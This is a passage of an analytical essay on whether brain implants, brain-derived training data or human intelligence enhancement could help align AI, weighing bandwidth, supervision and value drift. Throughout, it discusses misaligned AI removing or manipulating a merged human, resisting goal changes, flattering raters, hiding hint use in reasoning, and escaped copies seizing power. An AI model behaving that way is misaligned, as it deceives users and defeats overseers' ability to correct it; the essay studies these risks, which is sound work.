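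Musk envisions something stronger, a single integrated mind governed by human motives. But feeling like one mind would not show that human motives governed it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most volunteers did not notice, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Someone with an AI layer might likewise believe sincerely, but wrongly, that he had made all his own decisions. The idea of being an AI made sense to Urban one night, but he could not explain it to a friend the next day.

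niplav objects that the limbic system is a poor comparison, because the cortex and the limbic system are not two agents with different goals, one much more intelligent than the other. They also evolved together, and a cortex that ignored hunger would not have lasted long. An AI system has no such history. Even so, the cortex does not always serve the limbic system faithfully. Wait But Why describes a neuroscientist's proposal to use brain interfaces to give people the pleasure of chocolate cake without the cake, while their bodies received something healthier. Urban presents this as an attraction. But if an AI layer treated the cortex in the same way, it might give a person the feeling of having got what he wanted without the thing itself.

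### Is the channel really what slows us down?

Musk assumes that people could steer an AI much better if they had a faster connection to it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) found that the brain itself is slow, estimating that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does.

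The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* uses the example of an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* mentions a teenager who solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including the time he spent memorising it. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so memorising one takes log₂(4.3 × 10^19), or about 65 bits. If he studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, he took in about 12 bits a second. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains that Zheng and Meister went through a century of published studies, rather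 than running a series of new experiments, and kept finding similar numbers.

By this measure, Musk is right that thumbs are slow. People type on phones at about 36 words a minute, or 3 bits a second, while ordinary speech, at 160 words a minute, conveys about 13 bits a second. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits a second is close to the limit that Zheng and Meister would expect for anyone, with or without an implant. Jiang reports their half-joking prediction that someone with an enormous number of electrodes might communicate about as fast as someone talking on the phone.

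Some neuroscientists think the figure leaves too much out. Zimmer (2024) quotes Britton Sauerbrei, who points out that the nervous system also handles much unconscious information when people stand, walk or recover from a trip. But Sauerbrei finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and deciding what an AI should do is a conscious task.

Paradromics makes implants and would have every reason to resist the estimate, yet its own calculation makes matters worse for Musk. Suppose that the body has 14 main groups of joints, that each can take 10 positions, and that they can change 10 times a second. Describing the body's posture would take

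14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

The body can express far more than the conscious mind seems able to decide, so giving the mind a faster outlet than the body would not help much.

The best reply is that all these measurements come from people acting through their bodies, and thoughts might run much faster inside the head. Musk told Urban that he could picture a bouquet of flowers very clearly but would need a lot of words to describe it. A picture does contain more information than a sentence, but the one in his head may not contain all that detail, since few people who imagine a bouquet could count the petals. Somebody with an image generator can also describe the flowers in ten words, look at the result and ask for more red.

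Jiang agrees that nobody has measured how fast thoughts run internally, but he doubts that they run thousands of times faster than behaviour. Over evolution, the mammalian brain grew several thousandfold in volume, while its rhythms of activity hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the brain has to match the timing of muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. This evidence gives his doubt some support but does not rule out a moderate gain.

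Software can also decode things a person doesn't mean. A person's brain prepares words they never say and actions they never take, and an AI that acted on all of them would carry out ideas the person had already rejected. If the person had to approve each one first, the AI could act only as fast as they could deliberately choose. The AI could save time by predicting what they would approve, as a phone suggests the next word, but then more of the message would come from the AI.

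### A fixed gain against a growing machine

Suppose Zheng and Meister are wrong and an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI. niplav points out that this advantage disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. If the person and the AI were level before the implant, a second doubling of the AI's ability puts it ahead by two to one.

More generally, if an implant improves supervision by a factor of *k* and AI ability doubles every *T* years, the AI catches up after *T* × log₂(*k*) years. With one doubling a year, a twofold gain lasts a year and a tenfold gain lasts 3.3 years. Even a thousandfold gain, in line with the several orders of magnitude Musk hopes for, lasts only about ten years. Implants would improve too, but the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has historically doubled only about every seven years.

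This calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes that supervision has to improve as fast as the AI does, which may not be true, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A few extra years of good supervision would not solve alignment by themselves, but they could be very valuable if researchers used them to solve it.

A person who is too slow to supervise an AI also slows it down. Imagine a 100-minute job in which the AI works for 90 minutes and a person spends 10 reading and approving the results. Suppose an implant halves the person's time. The table shows how long the job takes as the AI gets faster, assuming it could also do the person's part.

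| AI speed, compared with today | Person and AI | Person with implant and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 minutes | 95 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10 times | 19 minutes | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 times | 10.9 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 6 seconds |

At first the implant makes the team the fastest option. By the bottom row the team takes about fifty times as long as the AI alone, so the company loses a lot of time by keeping the person involved.

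An AI might still keep the person it had merged with if that person improved the results. The Conversation suggests that people could be useful at first where machines are weak, such as in decisions that depend heavily on context, but that there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved. This has already happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against rivals who included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely finds a better move than the program's.

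A government could require human approval anyway. The law, rather than the implant, would then keep people in control, and it would apply equally to people using keyboards. An implant would make the law easier to obey, which might be useful, but people would still be tempted to break it.

### When the AI would rather be alone

Competition could remove the human part of a merged system even if the AI were not hostile. A misaligned AI would also have the motive Bostrom describes for resisting changes to its goals, so niplav expects it to try to remove the person or take away their control.

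An implant might make it easier for a misaligned AI to manipulate its user. Musk's AI layer would have to write information into the brain as well as read it, and niplav worries that a misaligned system could use this access to take control of the user. Humans have developed some defences against manipulation through speech because they have long had to deal with it, but they have none against something that manipulates their neurons directly.

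Brain stimulation can already change what people like. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man who was treated with deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never much interested him. When the stimulation stopped, he went back to his old favourites. His doctors had not intended this effect. A capable AI that was trying to change someone's wishes, and could monitor the effect on their brain, might change them much more, and the person might experience the new wishes as their own.

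Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the AI read from the brain but not write to it. The user would then get the AI's answers through his eyes and ears, as people do now, so this would be much less of a merge than Musk wants. Manipulation would also still be possible. If the user inspected the AI's internal workings, an AI that understood him well enough might arrange for him to see something misleading.

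niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned, or is not the kind of system that pursues a goal as hard as it can. With an aligned AI, people could merge safely but would not need to merge to be safe. With a misaligned one, merging would give it access to a human brain.

This conclusion is slightly too strong for the systems that might come before superintelligence. If an AI were mostly well behaved and no more capable than its supervisor, faster supervision might catch its faults in time to correct them. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav raised his estimate of the value of such research for alignment by about half, though he still thought other work was more promising. Musk, however, is worried about AI far more intelligent than we are. To control such an AI, the human part of a merged mind would have to govern something that could outthink it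 and perhaps alter it, so the original alignment problem would remain within the merged mind.

### Teaching AI with brain data

Philosopher Robert Long's 2021 post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* considers the more modest idea of using implants to learn what people value. Developers would train an otherwise ordinary AI system on recordings from volunteers' brains, so nobody would have to become more intelligent or merge with a machine.

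Developers already train AI on human judgements. Typically, a person reads two answers and picks the better one. The developers then fit a model that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

and they train the AI to produce answers with high scores. Each choice supplies at most one bit. If the person takes ten seconds to read and decide, that is 0.1 bits a second, or a hundredth of the rate that Zheng and Meister think people can manage. The channel really is narrow here. Brain signals might also show how strongly the person preferred one answer, or which sentence put him off the other.

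A simple version of this has worked. In 2017 researchers at MIT and Boston University had volunteers in electrode caps watch a robot sort objects. When the robot made a mistake, the volunteer's brain produced a characteristic error signal, and software could often detect it in time to correct the robot.

Human values are harder to read from the brain than the thought that a robot has made a mistake. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate goals separate from its plans and habits in a form that an AI could use. Even if an implant could detect every reaction, people do not endorse all their reactions. A juror may feel disgust at a defendant and set it aside because he thinks it is unfair. An AI that learned from the disgust would misjudge his values, even though it had read his brain correctly. The developers would have to ask him which reactions he endorsed, and he would answer no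 faster than he would without the implant.

Brain data also cannot reveal an opinion that a person does not have. If an AI proposed a plan with a disastrous flaw that the person could not see, their brain would show sincere approval. And an AI trained to produce signs of approval in the brain might learn to do so by flattery or deception, as it can when people rate its answers.

More data may not address the main problem anyway. *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* asks whether connecting AI to human brains could help it understand human values. One person replies that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI's thinking to aim at a chosen goal at all, not getting it to understand human values.

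The volunteers would also have to represent everyone else. Few healthy people would accept brain surgery to rate an AI's answers, so the best recordings would come from a small number of patients who had implants for medical reasons. Electrode caps would let many more people take part, but the signal they pick up through the skull is much weaker and blurrier.

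## Whether the line between humans and machines stops mattering

Some people think enhancement would solve alignment by making it pointless to ask whether a mind runs on carbon or silicon. Their argument doesn't need a human to control an AI system from inside a shared mind. It goes like this:

1. People fear AGI because it would be far more able than they are.
2. Strongly enhanced humans, and humans joined to AI, would also be far more able than people are now.
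3. The most able minds would then include brains, computers and combinations of the two, with no clear line between humans and machines.
4. So there would be no separate kind of mind left to align.

Someone who accepts the first two steps could just as well reach the opposite conclusion. If every mind far more capable than ours is dangerous, then so are enhanced humans, and people would have to align both them and the machines.

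The argument can go either way because step 1 leaves out goals. A far more capable mind is frightening if its goals conflict with ours, and we can infer little about its goals from what it is made of. Blurring the line between humans and machines wouldn't help much either, just as the lack of an exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain doesn't make Everest easier to climb. Companies could also still build AI systems with no human part. Those systems wouldn't have better goals just because more capable humans existed, though at best we would have stronger allies against them.

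Whether a more capable mind would be safe depends on what it inherits from ordinary humans and how far its values could drift from theirs. Who would remain unenhanced also matters, because those people would have to live with the results.

### What a modestly enhanced person would inherit

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans, unlike AI systems, come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else, and they think the smartest people share everyone else's basic concern for others. Developers can train an AI system to sound like a person, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect its motives to remain very different from ours and much harder to understand.

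They make this claim only about modest enhancement. The researchers would need just enough ability to work out how to design a superintelligence deliberately, rather than growing one through training as companies do now, and would not have to stay sane and decent while becoming superintelligences themselves, with minds millions of times larger.

Having the same kind of brain doesn't guarantee having the same values. The human brain has hardly changed in two thousand years, so the Romans who cheered as men killed each other in the arena had the same brain architecture and emotions as people today who would be appalled. All humans reliably inherit only a few basic dispositions: attachment to family and friends, fear of pain, some sympathy for others and a wish for their approval.

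Whether that is enough depends on the standard. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asked only for a significant chance that an AI system would leave anyone alive. Nearly all humans meet that standard, including most dictators, because they want people to rule. Far fewer would meet the usual standard of alignment, which is to pursue goals humanity would endorse, even if nobody could stop them from doing otherwise.

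Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker "human alignment problem" would remain. People hired to do a job have interests of their own, which matters much more when the job is to build a superintelligence. They call it entirely reasonable to worry that these people might seize power, though they think careful selection, slow enhancement and a good institution could manage the risk.

A modestly enhanced person would be fairly safe because he would still be much like everyone else. But that similarity also means he doesn't fit the argument about carbon and silicon. Someone a step or two above von Neumann would be far less capable than a superintelligence, so AI would still be a separate kind of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim otherwise, since they want enhanced people to design a safe superintelligence rather than compete with an unsafe one.

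### Hybrids and emulated brains

To make a human mind far more capable, engineers would have to add something to the brain or change what is already there. Adding a powerful AI system would create a hybrid. The human part would inherit everything an ordinary person does, but the AI part would still get its goals from training.

A hybrid's values could also drift through software updates. AI companies often replace their models within a year. Over ten years, the AI part of a hybrid might change completely a dozen times, and developers would have to align each new version. Everyone with the same supplier might change on the same day. People without the device would then be dealing with a large group whose values depended partly on one company's latest release.

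Whole brain emulation is a better test of the argument because it would run a human mind entirely on a computer. In the usual proposal, scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and trace every neuron and connection. They would then estimate the strength of each connection, and a computer would calculate how activity spreads through the network. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is far from a working emulation.

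A perfect emulation would start with exactly the donor's values, which makes it the best case for the view that running on silicon doesn't matter. Its values might be closer to those of ordinary people than the values of a living person with heavily edited genes would be. If it also ran much faster than a brain, it would have human motives and be far more capable than we are.

An imperfect emulation could be very different. Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is much more likely with emulation than with the other methods, because those methods modify a working human brain, whereas emulation has to build one from scratch. Scientists partly understand the processes inside a neuron that take less than a second. Thinking also depends on processes that take more than about five seconds, and scientists know little about those. The structures below the cortex, which have a lot to do with what people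 want, are more varied than the cortex and would take more work to model.

Engineers might therefore get the reasoning right first and fill in the rest by trial and error, keeping whatever made the emulation work. A normal childhood would not have shaped those details. The emulation might remember the donor's life and solve the problems he could, but not care about his children.

Even a perfect emulation could change quickly. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 27 years in ten days, and few people have the same priorities at 57 as at 30. Its owner could also run many copies, which would grow apart as they had different experiences. Everyone who still had a body would remain unenhanced and have almost no time to notice the changes.

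Emulation would make some kinds of checking easier, though, because engineers could do things that are impossible with a living person. They could read every signal in the emulated brain, repeat a line of thought exactly, and try a change on one copy while leaving another alone.

### Are enhanced humans harder to align than AI?

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, thinks this lack of control would make enhanced humans harder to align than AI. He imagines a much larger programme than Yudkowsky and Soares, with artificial wombs and IQs that might reach the 300s, more than 13 standard deviations above the mean. At a rough guess of $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million children, about as many as are born in China each year. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so it would matter a great deal whether they shared its values.

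Millidge sees little reason to assume they would. The traits we worry AI might have are already established in humans, who want status, power and pleasure. Clever sociopaths can plan elaborate betrayals, and people often behave worse once they become rich or powerful.

He then lists what developers can do with an AI system but nobody can do with a person. The table compares these abilities with what people could do about someone who had gained 30 IQ points and someone who had gained 100 or more.

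| What developers can do with AI, according to Millidge | After a gain of 30 points | After a gain of 100 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its thoughts without its knowledge | Colleagues can't, but they can question the person and usually follow the answers | Colleagues may be unable to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one |
| Pause it or go back to an earlier version | Impossible, but an employer can dismiss the person and the police can make an arrest | Impossible, and the person might outwit both |
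| Retrain it or edit it directly | Persuasion and punishment should work about as well as on anyone else | Nobody knows what would work |
| Control everything it learns from | Parents and schools have partial control | Parents and schools may lose control much earlier |
| Copy a version that behaves well | Impossible, but faults differ from person to person | Impossible, and few others could restrain someone who turned out badly |
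| Run experiments quickly | A child takes about 20 years to grow up, but ordinary people provide useful evidence | A child takes about 20 years to grow up, and there are no natural examples |

Millidge is right that nobody can do these things to a human brain. But for a gain of 30 points, this is no worse than our current situation. People have never been able to read or edit one another's minds, so they rely on laws, reputations and other people who can fight back. These methods work because nobody is much more capable than everyone else combined. They might fail to restrain the people Millidge imagines, so his comparison is a much stronger objection to extreme enhancement than to modest enhancement.

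The comparison also makes AI look a little too easy to control. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Millidge points out that developers have other methods, such as decoding a model's internal signals. But they can use these methods to correct a system only while they control it, and they can't roll back a copy that has escaped to somebody else's computer.

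People can't be copied, which is also partly an advantage. Millidge observes that developers need to align only one set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), whereas every enhanced human would need aligning separately. But if developers get those weights wrong, every copy has the same fault. Enhanced people would differ in their faults, and most of them might oppose the few who turned out badly.

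Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI systems that we can pause, copy and edit, we have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. This doesn't follow for small gains in intelligence. Tools for correcting a mind are most valuable when its goals start out badly wrong. If an enhanced person starts out with roughly acceptable goals, they may need much less correction than an AI system.

Millidge also disputes that starting point. He argues that the morals we most want AI to have are learned rather than innate. People learn them from their culture, mostly through language, and these morals often restrain innate selfish drives. Language models learn from the same culture and already understand its moral ideas well. If so, humans have no special access to human values.

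The example of the Roman crowds supports his view of where the content of morality comes from. But people can understand a moral rule without caring about it, as con men often do. Children learn rules from people they love and whose disapproval hurts them, which probably helps them come to care about the rules. Researchers still disagree about whether training does anything similar for an AI system. A child with a 30-point gain would grow up much like other children, but one who could outthink every adult at the age of six might not. Millidge notes that even ordinary people often believe the opposite of what an authority tells them once they decide it is propaganda.

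Millidge also argues that it would be hard to respond if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Most people have few qualms about shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI system, but the enhanced sociopaths would have rights, and until they acted they might have committed no crime. He does allow that people would have some warning, since they could watch the first children grow up for ten to twenty years before those children became powerful.

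### Does intelligence make people behave better?

Some evidence suggests that more intelligent people are more cooperative. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave university students a reasoning test and sorted them into groups with higher and lower scores. The students, who weren't told how they had been grouped, then played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

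Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the others.

This seems to have come from foresight rather than kindness. When the experimenters asked students afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The lower-scoring students were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them much more later. The higher-scoring students punished defection at least as severely. In games that offered no short-term reward for breaking an agreement, the two groups performed about equally well.

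The higher-scoring students also cooperated much less when there was only a 50% chance of another round. The payoffs help to explain why. If the partner is also willing to cooperate, a player who cooperates until his partner defects can expect to earn 67 points more than one who always defects when the chance of another round is 75%, but only 21 more when it is 50%. If the partner always defects, the cooperator earns 13 points less either way. So cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance of having a willing partner is above 13/(13 + 67), or 16%, in the longer game, but above 13/(13 + 21), or 38%, in the shorter one.

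Enhanced people would often have to deal with less able people. When Proto and colleagues mixed students of different abilities, cooperation rose over time among both the more and the less able. The more able students did not seem to exploit the others, and may even have taught them to cooperate. But these students did not know each other's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation, because more able players had less trust in less able partners. In a game where the players preferred different outcomes but both did better by coordinating, the more able players tried to force their own preference when the difference in payoffs was small, but gave way when it was large. Enhanced people would usually know that they were enhanced, so the experiment with disclosure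 is probably the better guide.

None of these results is much evidence about minds beyond the human range. Cooperation benefited players in the prisoner's dilemma because a partner could retaliate. If one player could take 50 points in every round whatever the other did, he would have no selfish reason to settle for 48, and better foresight would only make this clearer to him.

The link between higher intelligence and less violent crime is encouraging, but it weakens when brothers are compared with each other. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) compared the conscription test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with their criminal records. The army sorted scores into nine bands, each about 7.5 IQ points wide. Among full brothers, 6.6% had a conviction for a violent crime. For a man at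 that average risk, the statistical model implies that scoring one band higher would reduce the chance of a conviction to about 4.5%. Comparing brothers with each other, which removes much of the effect of family background, gave a smaller reduction, to about 5.4%.

The study's top band began at an IQ of roughly 126, so it grouped clever men with geniuses. The study also counted only convictions, so its results could mean that intelligence makes people less violent or that it makes violent people harder to catch. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* also raises the second possibility about young offenders with higher IQs.

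In *Criminal genius*, Oleson (2016) surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 others with an average of 115.4 about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. The higher-IQ group reported more offending, which surprised Oleson. According to Rutgers' *Criminal Genius*, a review of his book on the research, high-IQ offenders were also tried and sentenced at a lower rate than others. These are self-reports from an unusual group, and some people may have exaggerated or lied, but the results don't support the idea that behaviour keeps improving as intelligence rises.

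### How values could drift

Value drift is a change in what a person or machine cares about as they or their circumstances change. A commenter on Tsvi's overview called it the hard part of alignment, because nobody knows how to make a mind more intelligent without changing its preferences. The commenter argued that this applies to humans as much as to AI.

Small changes could add up over many rounds of enhancement. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's values after each round have a correlation of 0.95 with their values before it, and that the changes are random. After *n* rounds, the correlation with the original values would be 0.95^*n*, which is 0.90 after two rounds, 0.60 after ten and 0.36 after twenty. Real changes might be smaller or cancel out, but because they could add up this way, someone could reasonably accept the "one or two steps" that Yudkowsky and Soares want and still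 refuse to go much further.

An enhanced person's values might drift even if the treatment did not affect them directly. The interviews in Oleson's research suggest that people with IQs above 150 may feel isolated because they find it hard to form close relationships with much less intelligent people. Someone with few ties to ordinary people might gradually care less about them. Benson-Tilsen suspects that a lack of peers already pushes some clever children towards ambitious projects that they can do alone and without permission, and that having many peers would make them more interested in working with other people. He says this is speculative. Having peers would probably make enhanced people less lonely, but it could also give them a group to be loyal to whose interests differ from everyone else's.

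Some changes in values would be improvements. An abolitionist whose grandfather owned slaves had drifted far from his family's values, and we are glad he did. If values depend partly on understanding, as Benson-Tilsen argues, we should expect more capable people to revise some of theirs, and we might even want them to.

It is hard to tell whether a change in values is an improvement or a corruption. Millidge observes that most past societies would regard our values as a terrible decline, although we see them as progress. He thinks it would be circular to declare in advance that whatever enhanced humans come to value must be right. If we said that about them, we could say it about AI too.

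One partial test is whether more capable people can explain their new values in a way that persuades others who have nothing to gain. Abolitionists could do this, at least partly, by describing what slavery did to people. Someone with an extra 30 IQ points could probably do it too. But if a much more capable person's reasons were too complicated for others to follow, the rest of us would have to take it on trust that his values had improved. If we could follow them only because he had simplified them, we might be responding to his skill at persuasion.

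### Choosing people for their character

An enhancement programme could try to select for good character as well as intelligence. With embryos, this would currently achieve very little, because genetic scores predict personality much less accurately than intelligence. If a score for kindness had a 0.1 correlation with the trait, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise kindness by 1.54 × 0.1 / √2, or about 0.11 standard deviations, even if the parents selected for nothing else. Selecting for intelligence at the same time would usually reduce the gain.

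Better data would help only up to a point. Researchers usually measure personality by asking people to describe themselves, so a score might partly predict who likes to appear kind. Millidge thinks working out how genes produce a trustworthy personality is at least as hard as working out how training produces an AI system's values, and much slower, because it takes about twenty years to see how each child turns out. There are also very few people at the extremes to learn from.

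Someone would also have to decide what counts as good character. A commenter on *Genomic emancipation*, an essay about genetic choice, strongly opposed letting parents select their children's personality traits, calling it immoral and likely to have very dark consequences. Letting governments choose might be worse, because a government that paid for a generation of geniuses would be tempted to select for obedience, which is easy to mistake for good character and would make the geniuses more useful to whoever was in charge.

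Adults at least have a past to examine, but selecting them for intelligence won't screen out psychopaths. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reviews earlier research and describes the link between psychopathy and intelligence as generally weak. The most intelligent candidates would therefore be about as likely as anyone else to lack a conscience, and they would probably be better at hiding it.

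Suppose 1% of candidates were dangerously callous. A group of 1,000 chosen without regard to character would contain about ten such people, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If screening removed nine in ten of them, one would still be left on average, and the chance of having none would be about 37%. An institution for enhanced researchers would therefore have to stay safe even with a few bad members. For instance, it could require several people to approve any important decision and give nobody sole control of the computers.

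### Who would remain unenhanced?

Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger from enhanced people depends largely on how many others have access to enhancement. Societies can usually restrain people who behave badly because the majority disapproves and is stronger. If only a few people can use a technology that increases their power, a minority with bad aims might capture it and escape this restraint, or the people who have it might start to behave worse. He therefore wants enhancement to be widely available, so that the majority becomes stronger too.

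A newcomer who commented on Tsvi's overview described feeling terror at the list of methods, because the newcomer was sure that only a small fraction of the world's population would get them. The newcomer expected the gap between rich and poor to grow enormously, and the world to become much worse for many of the same reasons people fear AGI.

Wide access is also hard to combine with the plan to use enhanced researchers. The group Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would be small by design, at least at first, so the majority could restrain it in the way Benson-Tilsen describes only if ordinary people kept control of its money, computers and buildings. They could probably do that if the researchers were only a little smarter than Einstein. It would be much harder with people seven standard deviations above the mean, who might get around the rules in ways their supervisors had never thought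 of.

Even if embryo selection and editing were free, they could not give everyone access to enhancement, because they work only on people not yet born. At ten million births a year, Millidge's trillion-dollar programme would take eighty years to produce 800 million people, about a tenth of the present world population. Unless a treatment for adults also worked, the people who voted and paid for such a programme would remain unenhanced, and in old age they would depend on those it had produced.

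## Why greater intelligence means greater power

Those ageing voters would have reason to worry even if the people they had paid for turned out to have perfectly ordinary characters. Much of what anyone wants depends on solving problems. An agent that gets better at solving them will get more of what it wants, including when others want something different. The argument that this makes highly enhanced people dangerous has four steps:

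1. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it wants.
2. This holds whether the agent's mind runs on neurons or on silicon.
3. Laws, elections and other checks on people work because nobody is much more capable than those who restrain him.
4. So a large enough gain in intelligence would endanger other people even if the agent wanted only ordinary things.

This is also the main reply to the idea that alignment stops mattering once the line between humans and machines has blurred.

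Mountain gorillas show that a being's power depends little on what it is made of. They are flesh and blood like us, and a male is several times as strong as a man. Only about a thousand are left, because people hunted them and cleared the forests where they lived. Most of the farmers who cleared the land had nothing against gorillas and wanted to feed their families.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of the third step in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, and that they were even more equal in mind than in body. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence might see through every plot and talk the plotters out of joining forces.

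The first step is the hardest to believe, since everyone knows clever people with no power and powerful people who are not very clever.

### How clever are powerful people?

Sweden's conscription tests are useful here too, because for decades almost every man took them at about 18, and they covered more than intelligence. A psychologist interviewed each man and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

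In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the intelligence test and interview results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the intelligence test, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He had done better than 92% in the interview.

Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive. The interview rating had a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. By these weights, an extra 30 IQ points would help a man about as much as an extra standard deviation in the interview rating. An extra centimetre of height would help almost as much as an extra IQ point.

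About 17% of the large-company chief executives came from the top 4% of men for intelligence, so a man in that group was about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. But the figures imply that his chance was still only about one in 2,000. Many intelligent men prefer other careers, such as medicine, so Adams and colleagues also looked at men who had gone into management. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management jobs had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief executive. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

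Politicians also score above average on intelligence tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish mayors had averaged 0.68 standard deviations above other men on the army's intelligence test and members of parliament 0.84, which correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. Doctors and academic economists scored higher than either group, though the economists had some of the lowest ratings for leadership. Family background doesn't explain most of the politicians' advantage, because they outscored their own siblings by 70% as much as they outscored the whole population. However, mayors scored lower than members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member.

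Among ordinary people, intelligence seems to account for a fairly small share of power. If power depended mainly on intelligence, doctors and professors would have run Sweden, but the men who ran it had some mixture of character, money, position, allies, luck and a desire for the job. Neither study measures all of these, so nobody can say what share is due to intelligence.

People can also change the world without holding high office, though they may not control the result. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publicly offering detailed surrender terms, but Truman apparently never saw the petition.

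So the first step is true within the human range, but the effect is modest. A gain of 30 points would probably make someone more successful without making him hard to restrain. We can't infer from the Swedish studies what a gain of 100 points would do. The gorilla example suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence outweighs nearly everything else, but it is an imperfect guide to what one enhanced person could do. The farmers had tools and knowledge that millions of people had built up over thousands of years, and a lone genius without tools would be defenseless against the gorillas.

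### What an AI system has that a genius lacks

The same level of intelligence could give an AI system much more power than it gives a person, because several other factors help turn intelligence into power.

| | Very able human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks at much the same pace as other people | Can write in a minute or so what takes a person an hour to type |
| Copying | Impossible; raising a successor takes about 20 years | Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run thousands of copies |
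| Lifespan | A few decades of working life | No natural limit |
| Coordination | Allies have their own aims and may talk | Copies start with the same goals and can share information quickly |
| Dependence on others | Needs other people for food, money, labour and force | Needs people to supply electricity and chips, until machines can do that work |

The ability to copy an AI system may matter most. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours. If 10,000 copies of an AI system worked day and night at human speed, they would put in 240,000 hours every day, equal to three careers, or thirty at ten times human speed. A thousand enhanced researchers working normal hours would need a year to do what the copies could do at human speed in just over a week.

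Human conspirators have a harder time cooperating than copies of an AI system would, because they have to find one another and then keep one another's trust. The copies still might not cooperate perfectly, since each might come to care about its own task, and developers could set some copies to watch the others.

An enhanced person would lack these advantages, which would limit how much harm he could do and how quickly. Others would have years to notice his rise. He would also need thousands of people to obey him, and they might refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. And he would eventually die. Stalin's last purge began with false charges against a group of doctors, and his successors dropped the case within a month of his death.

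These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because people have done terrible things without any of an AI system's advantages. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and their scores averaged about 128, ranging from 106 to 143. Millions of people are as clever, but these men were so dangerous because they controlled a modern state. An enhanced person, too, would only need to take charge of an existing army rather than build one.

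He could also gain an AI system's advantages by using one that obeyed him. With enough obedient copies of it he would need few officials, and with robot soldiers he would not have to worry about a mutiny. If the AI could keep him alive or run an emulation of his brain, his rule might continue past a normal human lifespan. By then, controlling the AI would matter more than being enhanced.

### When only a few people have it

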